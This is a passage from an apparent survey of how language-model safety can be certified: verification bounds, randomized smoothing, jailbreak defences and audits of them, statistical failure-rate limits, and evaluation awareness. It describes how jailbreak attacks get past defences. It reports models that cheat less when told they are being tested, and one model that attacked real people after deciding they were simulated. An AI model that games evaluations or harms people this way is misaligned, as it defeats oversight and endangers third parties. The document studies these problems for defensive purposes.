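Work on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has produced narrower results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified which token an attention head favours when all the embeddings in a prompt vary slightly. A head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated words. The verifier was tested on 60 sentences that repeat a name, with each embedding value allowed to vary by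 0.0005. For one head, it certified in every sentence that the favoured token would stay the same. For the other, it could do so in only one sentence. When the values could vary by 0.002, it could certify neither head.

These are proofs for the first layer only. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation, estimate its error by sampling, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their certificates as sound, but the largest error in a sample can be well below the largest possible error. They also derive a rigorous limit on the error, but it is much looser than the sampled estimate, and they keep it as a fallback. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, so the results for deeper layers are good evidence but not proofs.

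The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region of that size contains no sentence except the original, so running the model once would give the same assurance for typed text. The certificates may still be useful for studying how sensitive a head is.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with larger changes, including replacing words with synonyms, but verified only one layer at a time. The property they considered was that a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, stays close to what the layer computes. For each layer, they built the region from the values that a set of altered sentences produced there. They did not prove that the values for every altered sentence stay inside this region, because verifiers cannot yet carry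 the limits through the whole model. In assume-guarantee terms, they verified each layer without the guarantee from the layer before.

Duong, Le and Nguyen try to close this gap in *ZonoGPT*, published in September 2026. They present it as a step towards a representation of possible values that can handle large GPT models. It does not yet certify a language model that people use, and no published proof covers a realistic range of prompts to one.

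### What stops the bounds at the scale of language models

Memory is one obstacle. The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token by 768 numbers and has 3,072 feed-forward units per token in each layer. If all the embeddings of a 100-token prompt can vary, linear bounds for a single layer need a coefficient for every pairing of its 307,200 units with the 76,800 inputs. At four bytes each, the coefficients for the upper bounds alone take up 94 gigabytes, although the model's weights fit into half a gigabyte. The verifier can compute the coefficients in batches, which takes longer, or divide them among several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) do the latter in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, borrowing methods that developers already use to train large models.

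Another obstacle is the labour of building a verifier. Albarghouthi notes that a verifier may need custom operations for every way of representing the possible values and for every property. Vibecheck suggests that AI may soon do much of this work.

More memory and faster code would not tighten the bounds. Transformers rescale each token's values in every layer so that their average is zero and their typical size is about 1. For any input, none of the 768 values can then exceed √767, or about 27.7, before the model applies its learned scaling. If errors accumulate until the verifier's bounds are no tighter than this, the bounds give no information specific to the region.

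Another possibility is that many of the properties are false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Better verification could not certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases. They also found that the simpler networks differed more from the layers they approximated in later layers. Both the largest difference an attack could find and the verifier's upper bound grew, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

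On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, while attacks failed to find a counterexample in 90.9%. About half the cases were left undecided, because either the verifier was too weak to find a proof or the attack was too weak to find a counterexample. Nobody knows how much each cause contributes. A complete solver could determine this for a small ReLU network. But the same solvers cannot do so for GPT-2, because its softmax and smooth activation function never become exactly linear, however finely a verifier splits the region.

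## Certificates from noisy copies of the input

Bound propagation has to follow a region of inputs through every layer of a network, so it struggles with large networks. *Randomized smoothing* uses only the network's answers. The system runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no small change to the input can alter the result. Earlier researchers had proved loose versions of this guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact version and used it to certify image classifiers far too large for the verifiers of the time.

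### From a vote to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each value in the picture changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that the network gives its most common answer, A, to a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The result of the vote then stays A for every change to the picture that is shorter than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

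The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual brightness values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "stop sign" for at least 99% of the noisy copies. No other answer can then have more than 1%, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. A change of that length could turn a single value from black to white, but if it were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard photograph, it would alter each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

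The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original picture, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the cloud. We know that the network answers "stop sign" on 99% of the original cloud, but not where the other 1% lies. The worst place for it is far out in the direction of the move, because the move increases the density of copies there by the largest factor. The worst possible network therefore answers "stop sign" on one side of a flat boundary and something else beyond it. The boundary must lie 2.326σ from the original centre to cut off 1% of the cloud. "Stop sign" keeps its majority until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary, which is at a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16 for σ = 0.5. Every other network with the same vote does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

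### What the samples can certify

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

This limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the true probability were *p*, all 100,000 copies would agree with probability *p*^100,000, which falls to 0.1% when *p* is 0.99993. The samples cannot rule out that value, so no certificate can exceed Φ⁻¹(0.99993)σ, or about 3.81σ. More samples help very little, since a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

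More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even though Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they reported these results for the best noise level at each radius:

| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
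| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Each certificate took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even, since the certificate only protects against wrong answers. The certificate also covers only the voting system, so it doesn't apply if a developer deploys the network without the vote.

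### Why text needs a different construction

Gaussian noise is numerical, so it cannot be added to a word. This alone does not rule out certificates for text, because the noise does not have to be Gaussian. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the argument works for any kind of noise, provided one can bound how much the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the input changes. For text, the noise could consist of deleting, hiding or replacing random words.

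A harder problem is that the changes that matter can be large. Someone who attacks an image classifier usually wants the picture to look normal, but a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a language model produce something it was trained to refuse, does not need to look normal. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that the text an attacker adds can be obvious to any reader and longer than the request itself. A certificate for changes of one or two words would not cover such attacks.

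### Erasing text and checking what is left

Kumar and colleagues designed *erase-and-check* to defend against attackers who add text to a harmful request. A filter model labels the whole prompt harmful or safe, then does the same for the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

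Suppose the filter recognises a request as harmful and an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end. With *d* = 20, one of the versions omits exactly those 12 tokens, which leaves the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt. The proof uses no noise and holds for any 12 tokens, however the attacker chose them.

The procedure therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the filter catches the plain ones. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller trained classifier caught all 120 in its test set. Kumar and colleagues report these rates as certified accuracies. The classifier's 100% applies only to those 120 requests, since a filter that missed 2% of requests in general would still have about a 9% chance of catching them all.

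A majority vote over the same versions could certify at most *d*/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check can certify more because it rejects a prompt if even one version is labelled harmful. This rule makes sense when the developer's main concern is missing a harmful prompt. It also causes more false alarms, since the filter has to classify every shortened version of a harmless prompt correctly. With *d* = 20, the procedure based on Llama 2 still accepted 97% of harmless prompts.

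The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra text. For a 40-token prompt and *d* = 20, there are 21 versions to check if the text comes at the end, 611 if it forms one block anywhere, and about 619 billion if its tokens can be scattered. With the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to allow for just six scattered tokens.

The guarantee applies only when the attacked prompt still contains, word for word, a request that the filter recognises. It does not cover attacks that rewrite the request instead of adding to it.

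### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes a different assumption, based on the observation that the strings automated attacks add to a request tend to stop working after a few random character changes. The defence makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not, and the system returns a reply with the majority label.

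The certificate assumes that the added string is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. The chance α that a single copy defeats the attack is then a matter of counting. Take a 168-character prompt in which the attacker added 95 characters, and suppose the attack fails once 8 of these change. If the defence redraws 16 characters at random, at least 8 of the added ones change with probability 0.78. The chance that at least half of *N* copies defeat the attack is

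∑ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.78, this comes to 99%. But voting helps only if a single copy usually succeeds. With α = 0.4, ten copies would defeat the attack just 37% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

Robey and colleagues typically needed no more than 20 copies, compared with 100,000 for images, because they derive α from the assumption rather than measuring it on the prompt that arrives. In image smoothing, the vote on a picture provides the evidence, and the theorem holds for every network. The SmoothLLM certificate depends on a claim about attackers' behaviour, which no one can confirm for an attack that has not happened yet.

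In tests, the defence worked very well against the attacks that inspired it, cutting the success rate of one automated attack on the model Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. The success rate of an attack that writes in ordinary sentences fell only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The noise also made harmless use less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

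### Allowing some attacks to survive

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (November 2025), Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether attacks fail once a fixed number of characters have changed. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, success rates declined gradually as more characters changed, and did not reach zero. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, *(k, ε)-unstable*, under which the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* of the added characters have changed. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that *k* or more of those characters change.

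In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to defeat 95% of attacks and sets ε at 0.05. A curve fitted to the measurements on Llama 2 gives *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with 100 added characters, where the defence changes 24 characters in total, α is about 0.93. They recommend ten copies, for which their formula gives a 99.998% chance of defeating an attack. Two copies already give 99.5%, because a tie counts as a successful defence.

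These figures are too optimistic, because the fitted curve gives an average over many attack prompts while the formula needs ε to hold for each one. Suppose 5% of attack prompts survive any amount of noise and the rest always fail after six changes. The average is still 0.05, but no number of copies will stop the 5%, so the defence can never defeat more than 95% of attacks. Measuring ε separately for each prompt would fix the calculation only for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

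### Two defences from 2026

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to the original theorem. Its method hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy and takes a vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes *r* tokens, some copies will hide all of them, and the model's behaviour on those copies cannot change. Simple counting gives the share ρ of such copies, so this certificate requires no assumption about how fragile attacks are.

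Cheng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 89.4% and an average radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the tokens visible, using 100,000 copies per certificate. These radii cannot be right, because each token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complied whenever it saw one particular token would comply in 70% of the copies, enough to change the majority vote, so the method cannot certify even one change. The error is in the statement of the theorem, which requires the winning answer to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, whereas the proof arrives at 2(1 − ρ). Even under the mistaken condition, 100,000 copies could certify a radius of at most seven tokens.

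With the correct condition, the method has to hide more than half of the tokens. If only 10% are visible, it can certify up to six changes, but the model then scored 34.2% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. The paper reports that the defence cut the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That measurement does not depend on the theorem, so the defence may still be useful without its certificate.

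In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, added a repair step to SmoothLLM. After disturbing each copy, the system rewrites it as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. If a model does the rewriting, ten copies need about 20 calls, not counting the judge. The guarantee is that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε, provided a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

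1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2*N*))

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the required probability for a single copy is about 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact formula for ten votes requires only about 0.70. A larger problem is that the theorem does not show that a single copy reaches either figure. A developer can measure the refusal rate on known attacks, but the theorem then describes only how voting improves on that rate.

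### Testing the assumptions

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audits these defences. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were in fluent language, and their harmful intent lay in the meaning of the whole text, so they contained no added string to erase or disrupt. For each defence, the researchers wrote down in advance what they would observe if its assumption failed.

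Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. The rate was 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check, so neither made a detectable difference. The success rate was the same whether erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The choice of model mattered far more, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence and one complied with 56.

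In the audit, 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence also did worse than the model alone. The attack success rate rose most on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. This is weak evidence that the defence did harm. On the same model, the rate fell from 24% to 11% with a filter for statistically unusual text, but the filter never flagged a prompt and so could not have caused the fall. Differences of this size evidently arose from chance or from how the tests were run and scored. Five of the 11 increases also involved defences that only block prompts, which cannot make a model more willing to comply.

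The prompts lay outside the domains that the theorems behind SmoothLLM and erase-and-check cover, so the results do not refute those theorems. Pratap and colleagues write that when an attack does not meet the condition, "the certificate is silent", meaning that it guarantees nothing. The user then has whatever protection the model itself provides, perhaps slightly less because of the noise, and a developer who relied on the certificate may have left out other safeguards. The developer cannot treat such prompts as rare exceptions, because attackers will choose the kind that works.

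### A perturbation set for meaning

A certificate against fluent attacks would have to cover every rewording of a given harmful request. Some defences already use roughly the right kind of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presents one that votes over paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites of the prompt, but Pratap and colleagues note that the paper makes no formal claim for it. In their audit, the attacks succeeded against this defence 16% of the time. Faithful rewrites preserve the harmful intent, so the defence works only if the model recognises that intent in at least half of them.

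Smoothing would also need a limit on how much the distribution of rewrites can differ between two prompts that mean the same thing. When the noise hides tokens, counting provides this limit. When a language model writes the paraphrases, a developer can compare their distributions for two known prompts, but the certificate has to cover prompts that nobody has written yet. Lists of synonyms precisely define a set of rewordings but leave out most ways to reword a sentence. Embedding distance covers more rewordings but also includes sentences with different meanings.

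No one yet knows whether any set of prompts is both broad enough to contain the rewordings attackers use and defined precisely enough for a proof. A program that could decide whether any prompt belonged to the set would already be the filter developers need. A proof might require only something weaker, such as a rewriter that turns all prompts with the same meaning into nearly the same text, but so far developers could test such a rewriter only on rewordings someone has thought of.

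## Bounding the failure rate from test samples

A developer who cannot define the set of prompts a proof should cover can still draw prompts at random, count the failures and compute a confidence bound on the failure rate. The method is the same for models of any size.

### From clean tests to a limit

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests independently. The chance that the model fails on none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Let α be the share of the time that the tester is willing to be wrong, say 5%. The chance of a clean record is exactly α when

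*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

and it is smaller for any larger *p*. After a clean record, the tester reports that the failure rate is at most this value. The report is false only if the true rate is higher and the record came out clean anyway, which happens less than 5% of the time.

With 3,000 clean samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the system could still fail 10,000 times in 10 million requests. At the same confidence, *n* clean samples give a limit close to 3/*n*, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. Dividing the limit by ten always takes ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many (6,900 instead of 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%). To certify much lower failure rates, testers need methods that do more than count failures in a sample.

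Clopper and Pearson worked out the general case in 1934. If the tester sees *x* failures, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

∑ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = α, for *k* from 0 to *x*

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing *x* or fewer failures. At any higher failure rate, so few failures would be too unlikely. When *x* = 0, the sum has one term and the formula reduces to the one above.

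| Failures seen | Limit from 3,000 samples | Samples needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 |

To get a lower limit as well, a tester splits α between the two limits. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version, in which 3,000 clean samples give an upper limit of 0.12%. Three harmful replies in a thousand give a range from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the true rate could be about three times the observed 0.3%, or a fifth of it. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower limit stays at zero until the tester sees a failure, which can take an enormous number of samples if the harm is rare.

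### Prompts drawn by a program

To apply the formula to a language model, a tester needs a distribution of prompts and a way to draw independent samples from it. The programming language Lumos provides both. The user builds a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text, such as questions or facts, and whose edges join related pieces. A Lumos program picks a random part of the graph, using weights the user sets, and inserts the text into a template to make a prompt. Other tools can turn the prompt into a picture or a recording. The program then counts how often the system behaves as required and computes Clopper–Pearson limits.

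Chaudhary and colleagues use it to encode a long-conversation test that Wang and colleagues designed in 2025. The test uses a graph in which each node is a question meant to elicit a harmful reply, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program draws a random path that never repeats a question, and a tester puts the questions to the model in that order. If any reply is harmful, the conversation counts as one failure. The resulting limit therefore applies to conversations, not single replies.

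Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether Qwen-3 (4B), a small open-weight model, reveals private email information. They sampled adversarial prompts, ran the verifier BEAVER on each, and concluded with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing the information when given such a prompt. This bound does not apply to ordinary users, who do not send adversarial prompts.

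A failed sample also comes with the prompt that caused it, so an engineer can act on it more easily than on a percentage. In driving scenarios, for example, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the vision-language model Llava could overlook a nearby road barrier and advise the car to drive ahead.

Lumos makes the samples independent by construction, which testers who write their own scripts can easily get wrong. But nothing ensures that the questions sampled from the graph resemble those people will ask. If one tester gives medical questions twice the weight that another does, the two will certify different failure rates for the same model, and both rates can be correct, each for its own mix of questions.

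### When the test data helped to choose the system

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3,000 prompts, finds four failures, fixes them and then sees no failures on a rerun of the same prompts. The 0.1% limit on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the developer changed the chatbot until it passed those particular prompts. The limit also doesn't apply if the developer tests several batches of fresh prompts and reports only the best result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts in one batch, but a 40% chance of passing every prompt in at least one of ten batches.

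*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for judge models that block attacks. The developer controls such a judge through its instructions and wants the version that lets through the most harmless requests while missing at most a stated share of attacks. The paper's simpler method, CPS, generates 20 versions of the instructions from training data and tests them all on separate data. Because the developer chooses among the versions after testing, CPS divides the permitted chance of error by 20. The chance that at least one of the 20 limits is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so all 20 hold together with the stated confidence, and the developer can pick any version that passes.

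Correcting for multiple candidates adds fewer tests than one might expect. If we allow a 10% chance of error, certifying that a version fixed in advance misses at most 10% of attacks takes 22 test attacks, all caught. If the version is one of 20 candidates, it takes 51.

CPS fails if none of the 20 versions is good enough. The other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting the instructions in response to the certification results, which would normally use up the test data. CRISP therefore restricts the information the search receives from those results. For each new version, it first computes a limit from the training data and rejects the version if that limit is above the target. Otherwise, it computes a second limit from the certification data. If the training limit is higher, the search receives only that fact. If not, it receives a rounded figure, which CRISP counts against a fixed budget. The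 search must stop when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tried both methods on two collections of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads. With two judges and three targets, this made twelve combinations. CPS certified a version in eight of them and CRISP in all twelve. Every certified version met its target on a third set of data that neither method had used. For the judge GPT-4o mini and a target of 10% on the harder collection, however, CRISP let through only 58% of harmless requests, compared with 84% for CPS.

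The targets were also loose, at 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks missed. With the newer judge GPT-5.4 mini on the same collection, tightening the target from 30% to 10% cut the share of harmless requests that CRISP let through from 89% to 78%. Even 10% is far above the rate a developer would want to certify for a serious harm.

### Certifying a judge on its own training data

*PAC-Bayes* bounds let a developer with few labelled examples train a judge on all of them and keep none back for testing. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for a guarantee that a rate is below some limit with some confidence. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* uses a version in which the developer decides, before seeing the data, how to divide the permitted error among all the judges that training could produce. CPS gives every candidate an equal share,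 but here a judge's share roughly halves with each extra bit in its description, so judges with longer descriptions get looser limits.

The developer starts from an existing judge and has to count only the bits in the adjustment to it, because the original was fixed before anyone drew the sample. Counting all of a language model's weights, which take up billions of bits, would make the limit useless. The paper's method, LoRA-GT, makes the adjustment very small. For the 32-layer judge Llama Guard 3, it can train one number per layer and store each in two bits, plus a 16-bit scaling factor that all the layers share, for a total of 80 bits. Giving each layer its own scaling factor would raise the total to 576 bits.

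Suppose the adjusted judge gets 10% of its 10,000 training examples wrong. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives an upper bound on its error rate on new examples of 14% with the 80-bit adjustment and 21% with the 576-bit one. LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of five judge models, four benchmarks and two measures of error. The size of the adjustment mattered more than the size of the original model.

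An ordinary held-out test can still give a tighter limit. If the developer trained the judge on 8,000 of the examples and it got 10% of the other 2,000 wrong, the Clopper–Pearson limit would be about 11%. The case for PAC-Bayes therefore depends on how much less accurate the judge would be if trained on less data, and on the value of knowing which adjustments generalise well. The PAC-Bayes limit also assumes that the original judge did not depend on the labelled sample, which is false if its makers trained it on the same public benchmark.

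Even a tight certificate for a judge does little to certify the model whose replies the judge labels. Every real failure is either flagged or mislabelled by the judge, so the true failure rate is at most the flagged rate plus the judge's error rate. If 3,000 tests with no flagged replies limit the flagged rate to 0.1%, and the judge's certified error rate is 14%, the limit on real failures is 14.1%. Certifying only how often the judge misses a failure would give a lower limit, because false alarms don't add to the real failures, but that rate would still have to be well below 1% for the limit to be tight.

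### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which the system blocks a reply. *Conformal risk control* sets this threshold so that the expected rate of a chosen type of error stays below a target.

Say a developer has scores for 999 harmful replies and wants to miss at most 1% of future ones. The method sets the highest threshold that misses no more than nine of the 999. A new harmful reply from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The system misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of happening. This holds even if the judge is poor, but the threshold is then very low and the system blocks many harmless replies.

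The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 replies that the developer might have collected. In about 46% of those sets, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold is above 1%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses at most 1% can allow only four misses among the 999. Related methods, such as the *risk-controlling prediction sets* that Bates and colleagues published in 2021, give this stronger kind of guarantee.

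Clopper–Pearson limits apply to a system that the developer has already settled on, whereas conformal risk control adjusts the system until it meets the target. This adjustment requires a score. Jawad and colleagues search over instructions instead because, they note, many hosted models do not supply one.

### Dependent samples and changing users

All these limits can be far too low if the samples depend on each other. Suppose a tester draws 100 customer requests and has a model reword each one 30 times. If the chatbot handles all the rewordings of a request alike, the 3,000 results contain only 100 independent ones, and finding no failures supports a limit of 3% instead of 0.1%. The tester can avoid this by drawing a new request for every sample. Replies within a conversation also depend on each other, so a conversation with twenty replies counts as one sample.

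A limit is also no longer guaranteed if future requests come from a different distribution, and Jawad and colleagues warn that their certificates do not cover attackers who adapt. They tested one such case, in which an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each attack and needed only one to get through. The instructions that CRISP had certified at 10% still missed no more than 7% of attacks, although the certificate did not guarantee this. Instructions from two ordinary optimisers, which aim for the best average score, missed about 80%.

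If a developer can ensure that no kind of request becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate can rise to at most *w* times the certified limit. With *w* = 5, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. No finite *w* covers a kind of request that never occurred in the test distribution, so the developer has to treat such requests as outside the domain and add their whole share of requests to the limit.

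### Models that recognise tests

Even with a perfect sample of requests, a tester has to assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, make this assumption hard to accept. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

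A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring the effect. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, and a judge scored whether those signs were connected to a real choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

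One small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the size of the effect by running Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The roughly fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore, although peralice calls the work tentative and the figures come from a single task.

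More samples would not have corrected this error, because they reduce only random error and this one came from the extra line. If a tester had run the task 10,000 times with the line and seen 700 cases of cheating, the 95% interval would run from 6.5% to 7.5%. A million runs at the same rate would narrow it to between 6.95% and 7.05%. Both intervals would be valid for a model that has been told about the benchmark, but both would exclude the 34% rate seen without the line.

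A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. A failure rate measured in tests could therefore be too high or too low, and evaluators cannot tell which from the tests alone.

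A tester might keep only the runs in which the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. If the model mentions this in 96% of 3,000 runs, 120 runs remain, and finding no failures in them gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the failure rate. That limit applies only to requests like those 120, which may be unusually simple. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Drawing test requests from real use avoids most clues that the model is being tested, and it works for common failures such as granting forbidden refunds. It works less well for the harms that worry people most. Ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to attack a company's network, for example, so testers have to invent one. After release, a developer can label a random sample of the model's real replies. If the labels are accurate, this gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate for the period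 sampled, but any failures in the sample have already reached users.

### Bounds that allow for a difference between tests and use

If a developer knew that the failure rate in use could exceed the rate in tests by at most *g*, a certified limit of 0.1% would become 0.1% + *g*, and the certificate would hold even if the system recognised the tests. More test samples can reduce only the 0.1%, not *g*. Experiments like peralice's measure how much the behaviour changes when a tester adds or removes one particular clue that the system is being tested, so they don't measure the effect of clues that nobody has noticed.

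The same difficulty arises for *w* when users change, because past records don't limit how large future shifts can be. Nobody yet has a general method for bounding *w* before the change happens, or for bounding *g* without observing the model in real use. A developer who quotes a failure-rate bound from pre-release tests is therefore relying on a guess about both.

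## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if a test set matched real use perfectly, 6,000 tests would have only a 0.6% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million failure. Yet a model that answers a billion requests will produce that failure about a thousand times. Statisticians have long estimated such rates by choosing tests that are more likely to produce failures, then correcting the estimate for that choice.

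### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester deliberately makes failures more common and gives each one less weight. Suppose the retailer's chatbot promises a forbidden refund whenever a message mentions both a product recall and a gift card. Each topic appears in one message in 1,000, independently of the other, so the failure rate is one in a million. The tester writes messages in which each topic appears half the time, and a quarter of them cause the failure. Messages with both topics are 0.5²/0.001² = 250,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/250,000 of a failure. If 250 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is 250/(250,000 × 1,000), or one in a million, with a typical error of about 5%.

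This works only if the tester steers towards all the important failures. Suppose the chatbot also fails on every message in Welsh, and five in every million messages are in Welsh. The true failure rate is then six in a million, but 199 out of 200 test runs contain no Welsh message and still give an estimate of about one in a million. The estimate is right on average only because roughly one run in 800 includes a Welsh message on neither topic. Messages on neither topic are a quarter of the test but nearly all of real use, so that one Welsh message counts as almost four failures and raises the estimate to 0.4%, over 600 times too high.

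### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs a score for how close each test came to failing, but the tester does not have to guess what causes a failure. Say the failure is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The tester sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets a threshold that a random prompt passes with probability 0.1. The tester then copies the 100 prompts and makes small random changes to the copies, undoing any change that takes the reply below the threshold, until there are 1,000 varied prompts above it. The 100 longest replies to these set the next threshold, and the tester repeats the process until the threshold reaches 20,000 tokens. With a suitable rule for accepting changes, each new set resembles random prompts that pass the current threshold, so the tester can multiply the probabilities of the steps to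 estimate the probability of failure.

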